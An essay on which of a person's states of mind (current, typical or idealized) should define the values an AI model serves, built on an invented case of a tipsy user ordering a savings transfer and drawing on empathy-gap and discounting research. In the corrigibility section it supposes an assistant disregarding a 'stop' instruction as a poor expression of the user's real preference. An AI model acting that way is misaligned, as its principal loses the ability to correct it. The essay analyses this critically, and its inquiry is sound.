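# Which State of Mind Defines a Person's Values

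## One person, many states of mind

A person's preferences change with their state of mind. The same person may rank two options differently when rested, drunk or frightened. Engineers who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system to serve a person's values therefore have to decide which state of mind defines those values. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. It also involves an older dispute in moral philosophy and welfare economics over which of a person's wants, if any, determine what is good for them.

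In an invented example, Nora tells her AI assistant at 11 pm, after some wine, to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. The assistant could transfer the money from her bank account at once. Nora has thought about the restaurant on other days too, and her view depends on her state of mind. In the table, a positive number means she favours investing, a negative number means she favours keeping the money, and zero would mean indifference.

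| Nora's state | How strongly she favours investing | Share of her waking time |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | −1 | 50% |
| Stressed | −4 | 40% |
| Tipsy | +8 | 10% |
| Asleep | no report | none |

Nora is tipsy for only a tenth of her waking time, but that is when her preference is strongest. When she is rested, she is close to indifferent. The table puts all her states on one scale, so +8 is twice as strong as −4. Using a single scale like this would be a large assumption for a real person.

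The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, adds that the evaluation must be total, meaning that it takes everything into account. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes that economists need any such definition. The dispute makes little difference in Nora's case, because a person can take everything into account while tipsy.

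*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. Values, such as health or honesty, supply the reasons, and people construct their preferences from them. Nora values both security and loyalty to her friend. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) models preferences as depending on which properties of the options are salient to the person at the time. On that model, wine could reverse Nora's ranking without changing her underlying values, by making the friendship more salient and the risk of loss less so. Or the wine may change what she cares about for a few hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidence for real preference change, including the way feeding behaviour follows blood sugar. If only salience shifts, a state in which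 Nora considers everything relevant looks like a correction of the others, but if her values themselves shift, it is much less clear that any of her states should correct the rest.

Nora is the assistant's *principal*, the person whose values it should serve. A *reference state* is the mental state, actual or hypothetical, whose preferences define a person's values. There are three main candidates. The *current state* is the one she is in when somebody has to decide. Tonight that is the tipsy state, which favours the restaurant. Her *typical state* is the one she is usually in. Measured by waking hours, that is the rested state, which narrowly favours the bank. The *idealized self* is a hypothetical Nora under better conditions for judging, in which she is calm, informed and has time to reflect. The table does not include her preferences. She might still favour the restaurant, because rested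 Nora is nearly indifferent and has not read the restaurant's accounts, and good accounts could change her preference.

### A ranking for each state

Let $I$ stand for investing and $K$ for keeping the money, and read $\succ_s$ as "better than, in the judgement of the person in state $s$". Nora's waking rankings are

$$K \succ_{\text{rested}} I, \qquad K \succ_{\text{stressed}} I, \qquad I \succ_{\text{tipsy}} K.$$

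Nora's three rankings are not inconsistent, because no single one puts $I$ above $K$ and also $K$ above $I$. A problem arises when someone drops the subscripts and talks about what Nora prefers without specifying her state of mind.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use the same device with reward functions, which give each outcome a number as well as a place in an order. They write $R_\theta$ for a person's evaluations in cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects the evaluation, including beliefs and emotions. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy (a complete plan of action for the AI) is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Nora's situation is ambiguous in this sense because neither act ranks first in all three of her rankings. Even if the assistant knew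 exactly how much she had drunk, its designers would still need a reason to let the tipsy ranking, or the rested one, decide. Carroll and colleagues describe that as a normative choice, which the formal structure of the problem may not settle.

To choose a reference state is to adopt a rule $f$ that takes all of a person's rankings, together with whatever facts about her the rule needs, and returns a single ranking $\succ^*$:

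$$f\big(\{\succ_s\},\ \text{facts about the person}\big) = \ \succ^*.$$

Some rules pick the ranking from one state of mind as $\succ^*$. The current-state rule uses the person's ranking at the moment of decision. The typical-state rule uses the ranking of her usual state, which requires facts about how she spends her time. The idealized-self rule is odder, because no one can observe the ranking it picks. That ranking has to come from *idealization*, the procedure that turns the actual person into the idealized self. Carroll and colleagues assume that the person could actually reach every cognitive state in their model, which is hard to defend for an idealized self with complete information.

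Other rules, such as averaging the numbers in Nora's table, build a ranking that may not match the person's own ranking in any state. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a more cautious rule for welfare economics. Roughly, $x$ ranks above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If Nora acted on her preferences in each state, she would invest when tipsy and keep the money when rested, so the rule would rank neither option above the other.

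The notation simplifies by treating each state as having one settled ranking, whereas rested Nora's −1 may be the result of loyalty and caution nearly cancelling out. *The self-unalignment problem*, an online essay on alignment, models a person as a set of parts with different goals, plus a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean either what the parts want or what the mechanism produces. The notation also leaves out dates. Rested Nora next year, with or without a share in a restaurant, may disagree with rested Nora now. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) emphasizes this, and proposes judging a course of events partly by whether the person endorses it with the preferences they have at the end.

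### Three questions about one instruction

Researchers often use "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably, according to *Position* (2024), a review of work on alignment. Gabriel (2020) distinguishes such terms in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, and in Nora's case they differ. Her instruction is to transfer the money. Her intention may be to help a friend without ruining herself. Her revealed preference, the one her behaviour shows, may be to leave her savings alone, as she has for years. Her informed preference is what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Her interest is what is objectively good for her, whatever she wants.

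With so many candidate states of mind, it is easy to confuse three questions. The first is what Nora's values are, which a reference state answers. The second is what evidence shows them. Her words tonight, her bank statements and anything she said at breakfast all count, but gathering more evidence does not settle what it is evidence of. Behaviour is also a loose guide, because, as Gabriel notes, many different reward functions fit the same observed conduct. The third question, whose instruction the assistant should follow tonight, is about authority and risk, and a theory of Nora's values does not answer it alone.

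Someone could hold that the idealized self defines Nora's values but that the assistant should still make the transfer. It is her money, and a few glasses of wine do not necessarily deprive her of *capacity*, the level of understanding and reasoning above which law and medicine require others to respect a person's present decision. An assistant that overrode its principal whenever it inferred what a better version of her would want might do more damage than one that sometimes carried out a mistake. Someone could also coherently hold that tonight's preference defines Nora's values tonight, but that the assistant should wait until morning because it may have misread her message and cannot reverse the transfer.

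Sometimes a person has left two conflicting instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant, for her health, to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If Nora had said at breakfast that her savings were off limits after dark, the assistant would face the same conflict, and "do what she says" would not resolve it.

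Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that because preferences shift with time and context, an AI assistant should align with the normative ideal of a good assistant rather than with its user's preferences. This may well be right as a standard of conduct. But deciding what a good assistant does for Nora at 11 pm requires some view of what is good for Nora, and forming that view again requires choosing which of her states of mind to use as the reference.

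### Making something good and indicating that it is good

A preference can be related to what is valuable for a person in two ways. It plays a *constitutive* role if it makes something valuable for them, and an *evidential* role if it only indicates what is valuable for them.

If Nora prefers pistachio ice cream to vanilla, her preference is probably all that makes pistachio the better choice for her. The preference then plays a constitutive role. Now suppose that, when stressed, Nora dreads losing the money she has invested. Her dread need not make the investment bad for her, but it may play an evidential role by indicating that security matters to her more than she admits on a good day.

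Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, draws this distinction between theories of welfare. According to preference satisfaction theories, getting what one prefers constitutes being better off. According to the evidential account, which he takes from Hausman and Michael McPherson, preferences reliably indicate what is good for a person, provided that the person is trying to benefit themselves and is a good judge of how. Both conditions are doubtful for Nora at 11 pm, because she may be trying to benefit her friend and she has been drinking. Sarch (2015) argues more generally, against Hausman and McPherson, that someone still has to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough to be evidence of well-being.

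The same distinction applies to states of mind. Tipsy Nora's +8 could be constitutive, in which case investing is good for her, at least for as long as the state lasts. It could instead be evidence that the friendship matters to her more than she lets on when sober, in which case we should ask how reliably wine reveals what matters to her. One state can define a person's values while all the others provide evidence about them, so a defender of the idealized self can still use what Nora reports when she is tipsy or afraid.

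Fumagalli sorts the constitutive theories by whether they count actual, informed or ideal preferences. Actual preferences are those people happen to have in the situation at hand, and they correspond to the current state. Informed preferences are those people can form with accurate information and considered judgement, while ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Both correspond to the idealized self, but ideal preferences involve much more idealization. None of the three is defined by what is usual for the person, so support for the typical state has to come from elsewhere.

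### Four tests

A rule should have *coverage*, meaning that it gives a verdict in every state the person can be in, including sleep. Suppose the restaurant's offer lapses at 3 am, while Nora is asleep, and the assistant has to act or let it go. Whether Nora has a ranking at that moment depends on what a preference is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the word can refer to a disposition to choose, a subjective liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. Nora is presumably neither liking nor judging anything about restaurants while she sleeps, but she keeps her dispositions, as a sleeping pianist keeps the ability to play. A *dispositional preference* is one that a person would show under suitable conditions, even if they don't feel it now. Using dispositional preferences lets a rule cover sleep, but someone must then say which conditions are suitable, because Nora would show different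 preferences if she were woken rested than if she were woken drunk.

A rule should allow the person to be mistaken, so it should not make each preference correct by definition. Gabriel points out that ignorance or addiction can lead people to choose things that harm them. People who have had few chances may also come to want less than they otherwise would. If Nora believes that her friend's restaurant cannot fail, the rule should let us say that she has got something wrong.

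*Recognition.* The verdicts should be recognisably the person's own. This requirement separates serving Nora's values from serving good values in general. It is in tension with the error test, because the more of Nora's mistakes a rule corrects, the less the corrected Nora may resemble the one who gave the instruction. Fumagalli quotes the philosopher Connie Rosati's worry that an actual person might not recognise the judgements of their fully informed counterpart as authoritative.

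*Neutrality.* A designer should be able to specify the rule without deciding what is good for the person. Adopting any reference state is already a normative choice, so the most we can ask is that, once someone has adopted the rule, filling in its details requires no further judgements about how Nora ought to live. Even that is hard to meet. The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden, whom Fumagalli cites among the critics, call the notions of complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative". *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) attributes the difficulty to *meta-preferences*, preferences about one's own preferences or about how they should be formed. Requiring calm and time to ponder expresses a meta-preference, and some people feel that emotional moments reveal their true preferences. If Nora is one of them, a designer who builds calm into the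 definition has overruled her before the assistant considers the restaurant.

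## The current state as the reference

On the current-state view, whatever a person prefers at the moment of decision settles what her values are at that moment. If $s(t)$ is the state she is in at time $t$, then

$$x \succ^*_t y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x \succ_{s(t)} y.$$

At 11 pm Nora is tipsy and ranks investing the money above keeping it. By breakfast she has reversed the order. Defenders of the view that a person's current state defines her values can say that Nora's values changed overnight and that neither ranking was a mistake. On their account, her preference at each time constitutes her values at that time, even if drinking makes her a poor judge of other things.

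On this view, what Nora types can still differ from what she prefers at 11 pm. She might enter the wrong amount, or agree to the transfer because her friend is sitting next to her and refusing would be awkward. The view also allows for some mistakes of fact, as long as her preferences are about outcomes as well as acts. If tipsy Nora wants a share in a thriving restaurant and her friend is already insolvent, the transfer will not get her what she currently wants. But on this view she cannot be wrong, at 11 pm, to care more about the restaurant than about her own security. Anyone who thinks alcohol distorts priorities as well as beliefs will want a theory on which that can be an error too.

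The main attraction of this view is that the assistant defers to a person who exists and can correct it. If it misreads what tipsy Nora wants, she can say so, which an idealized Nora cannot do. Her answers do come from the state under dispute, so if the assistant asks "are you sure?", she may say yes only because she is tipsy. Even so, her ability to object is a real protection against the AI's misjudgements.

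The view also needs no counterfactuals, at least while the person is awake. The assistant only has to find out what Nora prefers now, not what she would prefer if she were calm, had read the restaurant's accounts, or had a year to think about it. Finding out can be difficult, but the question is about an actual person, and more evidence should help to answer it.

Finally, this rule leaves the designer little to decide. The designer doesn't have to list good conditions or measure what is usual for Nora. If she believes that her emotional moments show who she really is, a designer who adopts this rule will not overrule her during them. But suppose Nora thinks, when rested, that only her sober wishes should count. By 11 pm that meta-preference has no force unless she still holds it after the wine. The rule therefore favours whichever state she is in when a decision is due.

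The designer also has to say which moment counts as current. If the assistant could send the money tonight or ask again at nine tomorrow, the choice of moment determines the ranking, and an AI able to influence her state would have another way to determine it. A rival view, from Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in *Predicting Hunger*, is that when a decision has delayed consequences, the preferences that should matter are those the person will have when the consequences arrive. On that view, someone ordering lunch for next Monday should go by next Monday's appetite. On the current-state view, they should go by today's preferences, which might include a preference to suit Monday's appetite.

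### Why today's instruction outranks yesterday's

Alignment researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it treats itself as possibly flawed and makes sure its principal can still correct it. Suppose Nora tells her assistant on Monday to move a fixed sum into her savings every month, and on Tuesday tells it to stop. A corrigible assistant stops, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why Tuesday's instruction should take priority, and researchers have not settled the question.

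The current-state view suggests that Tuesday's preference has authority because it is the one Nora has now. But every instruction takes time to carry out, so if only present preferences had authority, her monthly order would lose its force as soon as she had finished giving it. The assistant could assume that she still wants the transfers until she tells it otherwise, but it would then be acting on its own estimate of what she wants. An assistant that trusts its estimate enough could disregard "stop" as a poor expression of her real preference. An AI that aims at its principal's current preferences may therefore be harder to correct than one that follows instructions.

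Tuesday's Nora usually knows more than Monday's Nora because she has lived another day, but that is probably not why her wishes take priority. People forget things, and the assistant should not ignore Nora because she can no longer remember why she set up the order. Deferring to whichever Nora knows more would also favour next week's Nora over Tuesday's, and would let the assistant refuse almost any instruction on the grounds that she will be better informed later.

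A more promising asymmetry is that on Tuesday Nora can know about Monday's instruction and mean to cancel it, while on Monday she could not know what she would say on Tuesday. Lawyers have a similar maxim, that a later law repeals an earlier one where the two conflict, and one justification is that the legislature presumably knew what it had already enacted. This explains the ordinary case, but it works less well if Nora has forgotten about the monthly order, or if she foresaw on Monday that she would waver and gave instructions for that.

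The best explanation for using a person's current state as the reference is that she must be able to correct the assistant. If an assistant gave every instruction equal weight, however old, and Nora had confirmed the savings plan every day for a year, she would have to cancel it every day for another year before the assistant dropped it. An assistant that always put the earliest instruction first would never drop it. In both cases she has lost the ability to correct the assistant, so a corrigible assistant must eventually let the later instruction prevail. Waiting a second before acting on new instructions would not make it less correctable, but waiting several decades would leave it uncorrectable in any useful sense. It is unclear where the limit lies between them.

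This explanation would hold even if Tuesday's preference to stop the transfers were foolish, because an assistant that obeys only sensible corrections decides for itself which corrections to accept. Corrigibility therefore concerns whose instruction the assistant should follow, and it does not support the current-state view as an account of what is good for Nora. It also does not clearly require the assistant to complete tonight's transfer at once, because Nora cannot take the money back and so could not reverse the transfer in the morning.

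### Sleep and anaesthesia

The restaurant's offer lapses at 3 am, when Nora is asleep. On the simplest reading of the current-state view, her values give no verdict:

1. One option is better for Nora at 3 am only if she prefers it at 3 am.
2. While she sleeps, she is not comparing the restaurant with the bank, and she feels no pull towards either.
3. Preferring one thing to another requires comparing them or feeling such a pull.
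4. So at 3 am neither option is better for her.

If this argument worked, it would also apply to a patient under general anaesthetic. Nothing the surgeon did could be better or worse by the patient's values until the patient woke up, which is very hard to believe.

The most natural response for defenders of the current state is to reject the third premise and appeal to dispositional preferences, which they need for waking life anyway. While Nora is reading an unrelated email, she isn't comparing uses of her savings, but she still prefers keeping the money to losing it. If she can have preferences without attending to them while awake, she can presumably have them while asleep.

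The difficulty lies in choosing the conditions under which such a preference would show:

5. To have a dispositional preference for keeping the money is to be such that one *would* rank it first under some condition $C$.
6. If the assistant woke Nora at 3 am, with the wine still in her blood, she would favour investing. If it let her sleep until eight, she would favour keeping the money.
7. So at 3 am she has both dispositions.
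8. Nothing about her sleeping state makes either condition the suitable one.
9. Whoever chooses $C$ therefore chooses a waking state, and needs a reason for the choice that the current-state view does not supply.

A defender has to resist the eighth premise, and the most faithful way is to use the waking state nearest to Nora's actual condition. The assistant should consider what she would say if it woke her now and changed as little else as possible. This method selects a state for its closeness, whether or not it is a good state for judging. Nora would be groggy, but she would give a definite answer in favour of the restaurant.

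Consulting the nearest waking version of a person gives a dreadful answer for the surgical patient, who would be in agony halfway through an abdominal operation and want everyone to stop. If the defender replies that we should imagine the patient awake but free of pain, they must explain why we should remove the pain but not the effects of wine. The obvious reason is that a person in agony is in no position to judge whether the operation should continue. That is a reason to trust people's judgment more in some states than in others, and it belongs to the idealized-self view.

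Another possibility is to carry over the last ranking the person had while awake. This suits surgery quite well, because the patient agreed to the operation beforehand. But some patients panic as the anaesthetic takes effect, and few people think this should cancel a decision made calmly the week before. With Nora, the rule keeps the tipsy ranking in force until she wakes, hours after it stopped being current.

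A defender could also count only the preferences that Nora would show whatever state she woke in. Many preferences would qualify. For example, she would want the assistant to call the fire brigade if her kitchen caught fire, whether she woke drunk, sober, frightened or annoyed. Her preference about the restaurant would not count, nor would any other preference that depends on the state she wakes in.

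So the repair works only for preferences that are stable across a person's waking states, but we needed to choose a reference state only for the unstable ones.

Counting dispositional preferences also causes trouble for the waking case. Tipsy Nora at 11 pm is also disposed to favour keeping the money, since that is what she would say if she were sober. In this sense she already has rested Nora's ranking. The current-state theorist has to add that a preference she is showing now outranks one she is only disposed to show. That may be defensible, but it no longer follows from the simple thought that her values are whatever she prefers at the time, because at the time she prefers both, in different senses of "prefer".

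### Hunger, labour pain and sexual arousal

Strong drives pose a different problem, because the person is awake and usually has a definite preference. Psychologists call states such as hunger, pain, fear, craving and sexual arousal "hot", and their absence "cold". People in one kind of state tend to be bad at predicting what they will want in the other, which is called the *hot-cold empathy gap*. For example, after a huge dinner we expect to skip breakfast, and when hungry we buy groceries we later regret.

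Read and van Leeuwen measured the gap with free snacks. They asked 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose a snack to be delivered in a week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. A week later they came back and let everyone choose again. They varied hunger by timing each visit either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, which gave four groups of 50 people.

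| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Chose unhealthy in advance | Chose unhealthy on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | about 55% | about 88% |
| Hungry | Full | about 43% | about 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

Some figures are approximate because, in two of the groups, the published counts and percentages differ by one person. The figures for the day itself follow from the number of people who switched.

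Being hungry while ordering raised the share of unhealthy choices by about 23 percentage points among people who would be hungry when the snack came, and by about 17 points among those who would be full. If people could predict their appetites perfectly, their hunger while ordering would have made no difference. People did allow for their future appetite, but full people underestimated how much they would want chocolate and hungry people overestimated it. Hunger may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers inferred it from the time of day, and office workers are also more tired at five o'clock than after lunch.

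The shift between the advance choice and the choice on the day was larger. About half of the employees ordered something unhealthy, and about five in six took something unhealthy when the food was in front of them. Of those who had ordered fruit, 62% to 82% changed their minds, depending on the group. Almost nobody switched from chocolate or crisps to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen do not attribute this shift to an empathy gap. The people who were hungry both times had only to consult their own stomachs to know what they would want, and they still ordered more fruit than they took. The researchers compare them to smokers who resolve to quit after one last cigarette. They explain the shift by *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever happens immediately. If $u_t$ is the benefit at time $t$, the value of a series of benefits seen from now is

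$$U = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^t u_t .$$

Here $\delta$ is an ordinary discount rate, and a $\beta$ below 1 reduces the weight of every benefit that is not immediate. In their example, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. The healthy option yields a benefit of 25 immediately and 200 in the next period, and the unhealthy one yields 100 in each. When both are available now, the healthy option is worth $25 + 0.5 \times 200 = 125$ and the unhealthy one $100 + 0.5 \times 100 = 150$, so the person takes the chocolate. When both are still one period away, all the benefits lie in the future, so the healthy option is worth $0.5 \times 225 = 112.5$ and the unhealthy one $0.5 \times 200 = 100$, and she orders the apple. Her ranking has reversed although the benefits and the discounting formula have stayed the same. A preference can therefore depend on when the person decides, even if her mood and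 appetite do not change.

*Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) applied the same idea to women's decisions during childbirth. The pain relief women have during labour often differs from what they planned. In *Assisting informed decision making for labour analgesia*, a randomised trial of a decision aid, 6% of the women had definite plans to use an epidural, but more than a third had one. For opioids, the figures were 1.5% and 22%. These figures measure what women received, which also depends on medical circumstances and on what staff recommend. *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia*, which recruited from prenatal classes, found that a preference stated in advance did not predict who had an epidural, although earlier research had found that it did.

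A survey at a hospital in Stanford, California, measured preferences more directly. *Survey of the Factors Associated with a Woman's Choice* reports that many women arrived with little desire for an epidural and came to want one during labour. The researchers suggest that these women had not known how severe the pain would be, and that the unit may have offered epidurals by default to get women through the hardest part. The women answered after giving birth, so they may have misremembered what they wanted on arrival.

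The best-known experiment on hot states concerns sexual arousal. In *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006), 35 male students at Berkeley answered questions on a laptop about what they found attractive and what they would do to have sex. Eleven answered only in their ordinary state. The other 24 answered both in that state and, on a different day, while masturbating to erotic photographs. The main comparison is between their answers in the two states.

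| Question (0 = no, 100 = yes) | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use a condom even if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Can a woman get pregnant even if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |
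| Can a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |

Twelve of the men answered a third time, again unaroused, and their answers were statistically indistinguishable from their first ones. Having been aroused had not changed what they predicted while unaroused.

Ariely and Loewenstein acknowledge the limits of their study. They did not observe behaviour, only men took part, and the men reported their own arousal at home, where nobody could verify it. Arousal might have made the men more willing to admit to things, although the effect was about as large for unembarrassing questions as for embarrassing ones.

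Another problem, raised by Imhoff and Schmidt in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, is that the aroused men may have answered carelessly, because they had to manage three panels on the screen while keeping themselves aroused. On the questions where the original researchers expected higher scores, the average rose from 36 to 53, near the middle of the scale, where random answers would also average. Imhoff and Schmidt therefore ran two laboratory experiments in which male and female students listened to erotic or neutral stories. They added questions about non-sexual things people usually hold back from doing, since careless answering or a general indifference to other people's opinions should have raised those scores too.

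In both experiments, arousal raised the sexual scores but not the non-sexual ones. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations for men and 0.51 for women among the 84 students in the first experiment, and 0.48 for men and 0.67 for women among the 86 in the second. However, these analyses leave out 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second because their reported arousal did not match the story they had heard. With everyone included, the effect was still just significant in the first experiment but not in the second ($p = 0.11$). The fuller analyses deserve more weight, because dropping people according to how they responded to the story partly undoes the random assignment. *Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 men and women, also found an effect, but a smaller one than Ariely and Loewenstein found. Arousal probably does shift what people say they would do, but by less than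 the original figures.

For Nora it matters whether a hot state also changes preferences unrelated to the drive. The evidence conflicts. Ariely and Loewenstein mention in a footnote that aroused men tended to make riskier and more short-sighted choices about money, whereas Imhoff and Schmidt found no spillover onto non-sexual behaviour. Crosby et al. (2021) describe an experiment in which people took more risks at blackjack after seeing photographs of attractive faces, with a larger effect in men than in women. They also describe a later experiment in which both men and women took more risks when aroused.

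Craving also affects plans for a time after it has passed. Ariely and Loewenstein cite a 2002 study in which people dependent on heroin put a value on receiving an extra dose a week later. Those who had just had their maintenance dose valued the extra dose about half as highly as those still waiting for theirs. Since the extra dose was a week away for everyone, their craving when asked should have been irrelevant.

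### What a changed choice shows

These findings are a problem for the current-state view, but they do not refute it, because a defender can accept all the figures above and reply that people's values vary more than they realise. Whether this reply works depends on what changed in people when their choices changed.

Sometimes the change was mainly in belief. If the Stanford researchers are right, many women had misjudged how much labour would hurt, and they revised their plans when they found out. What they cared about might not have changed. In the arousal experiment, the men's knowledge of the risks hardly changed, but they became more willing to take them. That looks more like a change in how much they cared about pregnancy, disease and another person's refusal. It could also be a change in attention. Ariely and Loewenstein describe a tunnel vision in which people lose sight of goals other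 than sex, and they liken it to the effects of alcohol. That would fit the idea that wine changes what Nora pays attention to but not her values.

Weak self-control is another possibility. An office worker can reach for the crisps while still judging that the apple would be better. If preference means an all-things-considered judgement, he prefers the apple even as he eats the crisps, and the current-state view gives a sensible answer. These experiments don't show how often this happens, because they recorded what people chose or predicted they would do, not which option they judged best overall. The defence would not help with Nora, because at 11 pm she judges that the restaurant is a good idea and so isn't acting against her better judgement.

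Even if the values themselves did change in some cases, it doesn't follow that the hot state is the one in error. The employee ordered fruit after lunch, then took chocolate instead at five o'clock a week later, and that difference alone gives no reason to favor the first choice. Most readers will favor it anyway because fruit is healthier. Read and van Leeuwen's terminology encourages this. They call an option a "virtue" if it brings more benefit than its alternative in the long run and less in the short run, and a "vice" if it does the reverse. Those labels depend on a view about what benefits people, and that view doesn't come from the pattern of choices.

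The empathy gap does show that people make mistakes when they predict their own choices. They make these mistakes in cold states as well as hot ones, so being calm does not guarantee self-knowledge. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had not yet put a hand into ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. A woman who plans her labour in a quiet room may also underestimate the pain. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused men were the better judges of how they would behave in the heat of the moment, but they could not check this because they had no data on the men's actual behaviour.

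A hot state can reveal something that a cool one misses, so a theory that discarded everything people say in pain or fear would lose information. How much a hot state reveals depends on the subject. A woman in labour has learned how bad the pain is, which bears directly on whether to have an epidural. An aroused man has perhaps learned how strong his desire can be, but that tells him nothing new about whether his date's "no" should stop him.

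The current-state view is also most convincing in cases like the epidural. If a woman who had planned to do without one asks for it in labour, few people would want the anaesthetist to hold her to the plan. They might say this even if they thought the plan was sensible and expected her to wish, a month later, that she had managed without. She is asking for relief from pain she is in now, so she makes the choice in the same state in which she bears most of its consequences. Nora, by contrast, would be choosing under the influence of wine that will have worn off by morning. Her savings would stay in the restaurant for years, so she would bear most of the consequences sober.

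## The typical state as the reference

If Nora invested, she would be sober for most of the time she lived with the result, so perhaps the assistant should go by what she wants on an ordinary day. On this typical-state view, Nora can be wrong about her values when she is tipsy, because what she wants at 11 pm may differ from what she usually wants. An AI would also gain less by choosing to ask her at a moment when her answer is likely to suit it. And the assistant can observe Nora in her usual state, but it cannot observe an idealized version of her.

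"Usual" is ambiguous, though. Nora's typical state could be the one she is in most often, or an average of all her states, weighted by the time she spends in each. A doctor might use the word for the condition in which she functions normally. What is typical of her could also be the preferences she keeps as her states change.

| Meaning of "typical" | While Nora sleeps | While Nora is tipsy | Restaurant or bank? |
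|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent state | Her rested ranking applies | Her tipsy ranking has no weight | Bank |
| Time-weighted average | The average applies | Her tipsy ranking has a tenth of the weight | Bank |
| Normal functioning | The ranking she has when awake and well applies | Her tipsy ranking has no weight, because alcohol impairs her | Bank |
| Whatever holds steady | Her steady preferences apply | Her tipsy ranking can show that a preference is not steady | No verdict |

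All four give the sleeping Nora some preferences, but counting hours does so only with an added restriction. If she sleeps for eight hours, she is awake for sixteen and rested for eight of those, so sleep and rest tie as her most frequent state. If she slept for nine hours, sleep would be her most frequent state, and her typical state would include no ranking. The obvious remedy is to count only waking hours. This is sensible because sleepers don't evaluate anything, but that reason has nothing to do with frequency.

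The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the states. If "rested" is split into "rested at home" and "rested at work", each taking up 25% of Nora's waking time, stress becomes her most frequent state. This doesn't change the result for the restaurant, because she favours the bank whether she is stressed or rested. But if a person's stressed and rested rankings conflicted, what counted as her values would depend on how the designer divided the states.

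"Normal functioning" could mean what is normal for Nora or what is normal for human beings. Being stressed for 40% of the day may be normal for her, but a doctor might still see it as a problem to treat. Either way, someone has to say what counts as functioning well, which is hard without a view of how people ought to live.

Looking for preferences that stay the same across states avoids that judgement, but it can't settle the restaurant decision, because Nora's preference reverses when she drinks. It works better for more general preferences. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values such as security and benevolence. The abstract values last the longest, but they do not determine particular choices. Nora probably cares about both security and loyalty whether she is drunk or sober, but she has to choose between them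 when she decides about the restaurant.

### Averaging needs a common scale

Let $v_s$ be how strongly Nora favours investing in state $s$, and $w_s$ the share of her waking time she spends in it. Her weighted average is

$$\sum_s w_s v_s = 0.5(-1) + 0.4(-4) + 0.1(8) = -1.3,$$

so she should keep the money. If her tipsy score were 25 instead of 8, the average would be $-0.5 - 1.6 + 2.5 = +0.4$, and she should invest.

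It is hard to say what would make 25 the right number. Suppose that tipsy Nora also favours going dancing by 4 points and ordering another bottle by 2. If we multiply all her tipsy scores by 3.125, the 8, 4 and 2 become 25, 12.5 and 6.25. She would still make the same choices while tipsy, even between gambles, because those choices depend only on how her tipsy scores compare with one another. Her choices in each state can therefore fix a scale for that state, but they can't show how many rested points a tipsy point is worth. Her tone of voice is no better guide, since wine makes many people more emphatic about everything.

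Economists have the same trouble when they add up the welfare of different people. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, apply the theory behind such sums to a single person who chooses differently in different "frames", meaning conditions that affect her choice but not what is good for her. They imagine a planner who wants what is best for her but doesn't know which frame reveals it. If the planner's judgements meet certain consistency conditions, they must amount to maximizing a weighted sum of her utility in each frame. Some common scale for comparing utility across frames must then exist, but the proof does not identify it.

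In their model, a weight can be the probability that a given frame is the one that reveals what the person should choose, or a philosophical judgement about how much that frame should count. Nora's 10% is instead a fact about how she spends her evenings, so someone who uses it as a weight is assuming that a state deserves influence in proportion to how long it lasts.

The assistant could use money as a common scale by asking Nora, in each state, how much she would pay to get her way. Naik and Reck show that this works only if there is a starting point at which she is equally well off in every state, and extra money is worth the same to her in all of them. If wine makes her careless with money, her carelessness will inflate the sum she names when tipsy. Reported happiness could also serve as the scale, but Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky found, using a laboratory experiment and surveys about economic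 decisions, that happiness and satisfaction do not capture everything that matters to welfare.

A defender of averaging could reply that Nora has the same brain whether or not she has been drinking, so her scales should be roughly alike. Some philosophers have similarly argued that people's utilities are comparable because we all belong to one species. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, finds that argument unconvincing as it stands. The argument may be stronger for two states of one person than for two people, but alcohol affects the brain that is supposed to keep Nora's scales alike.

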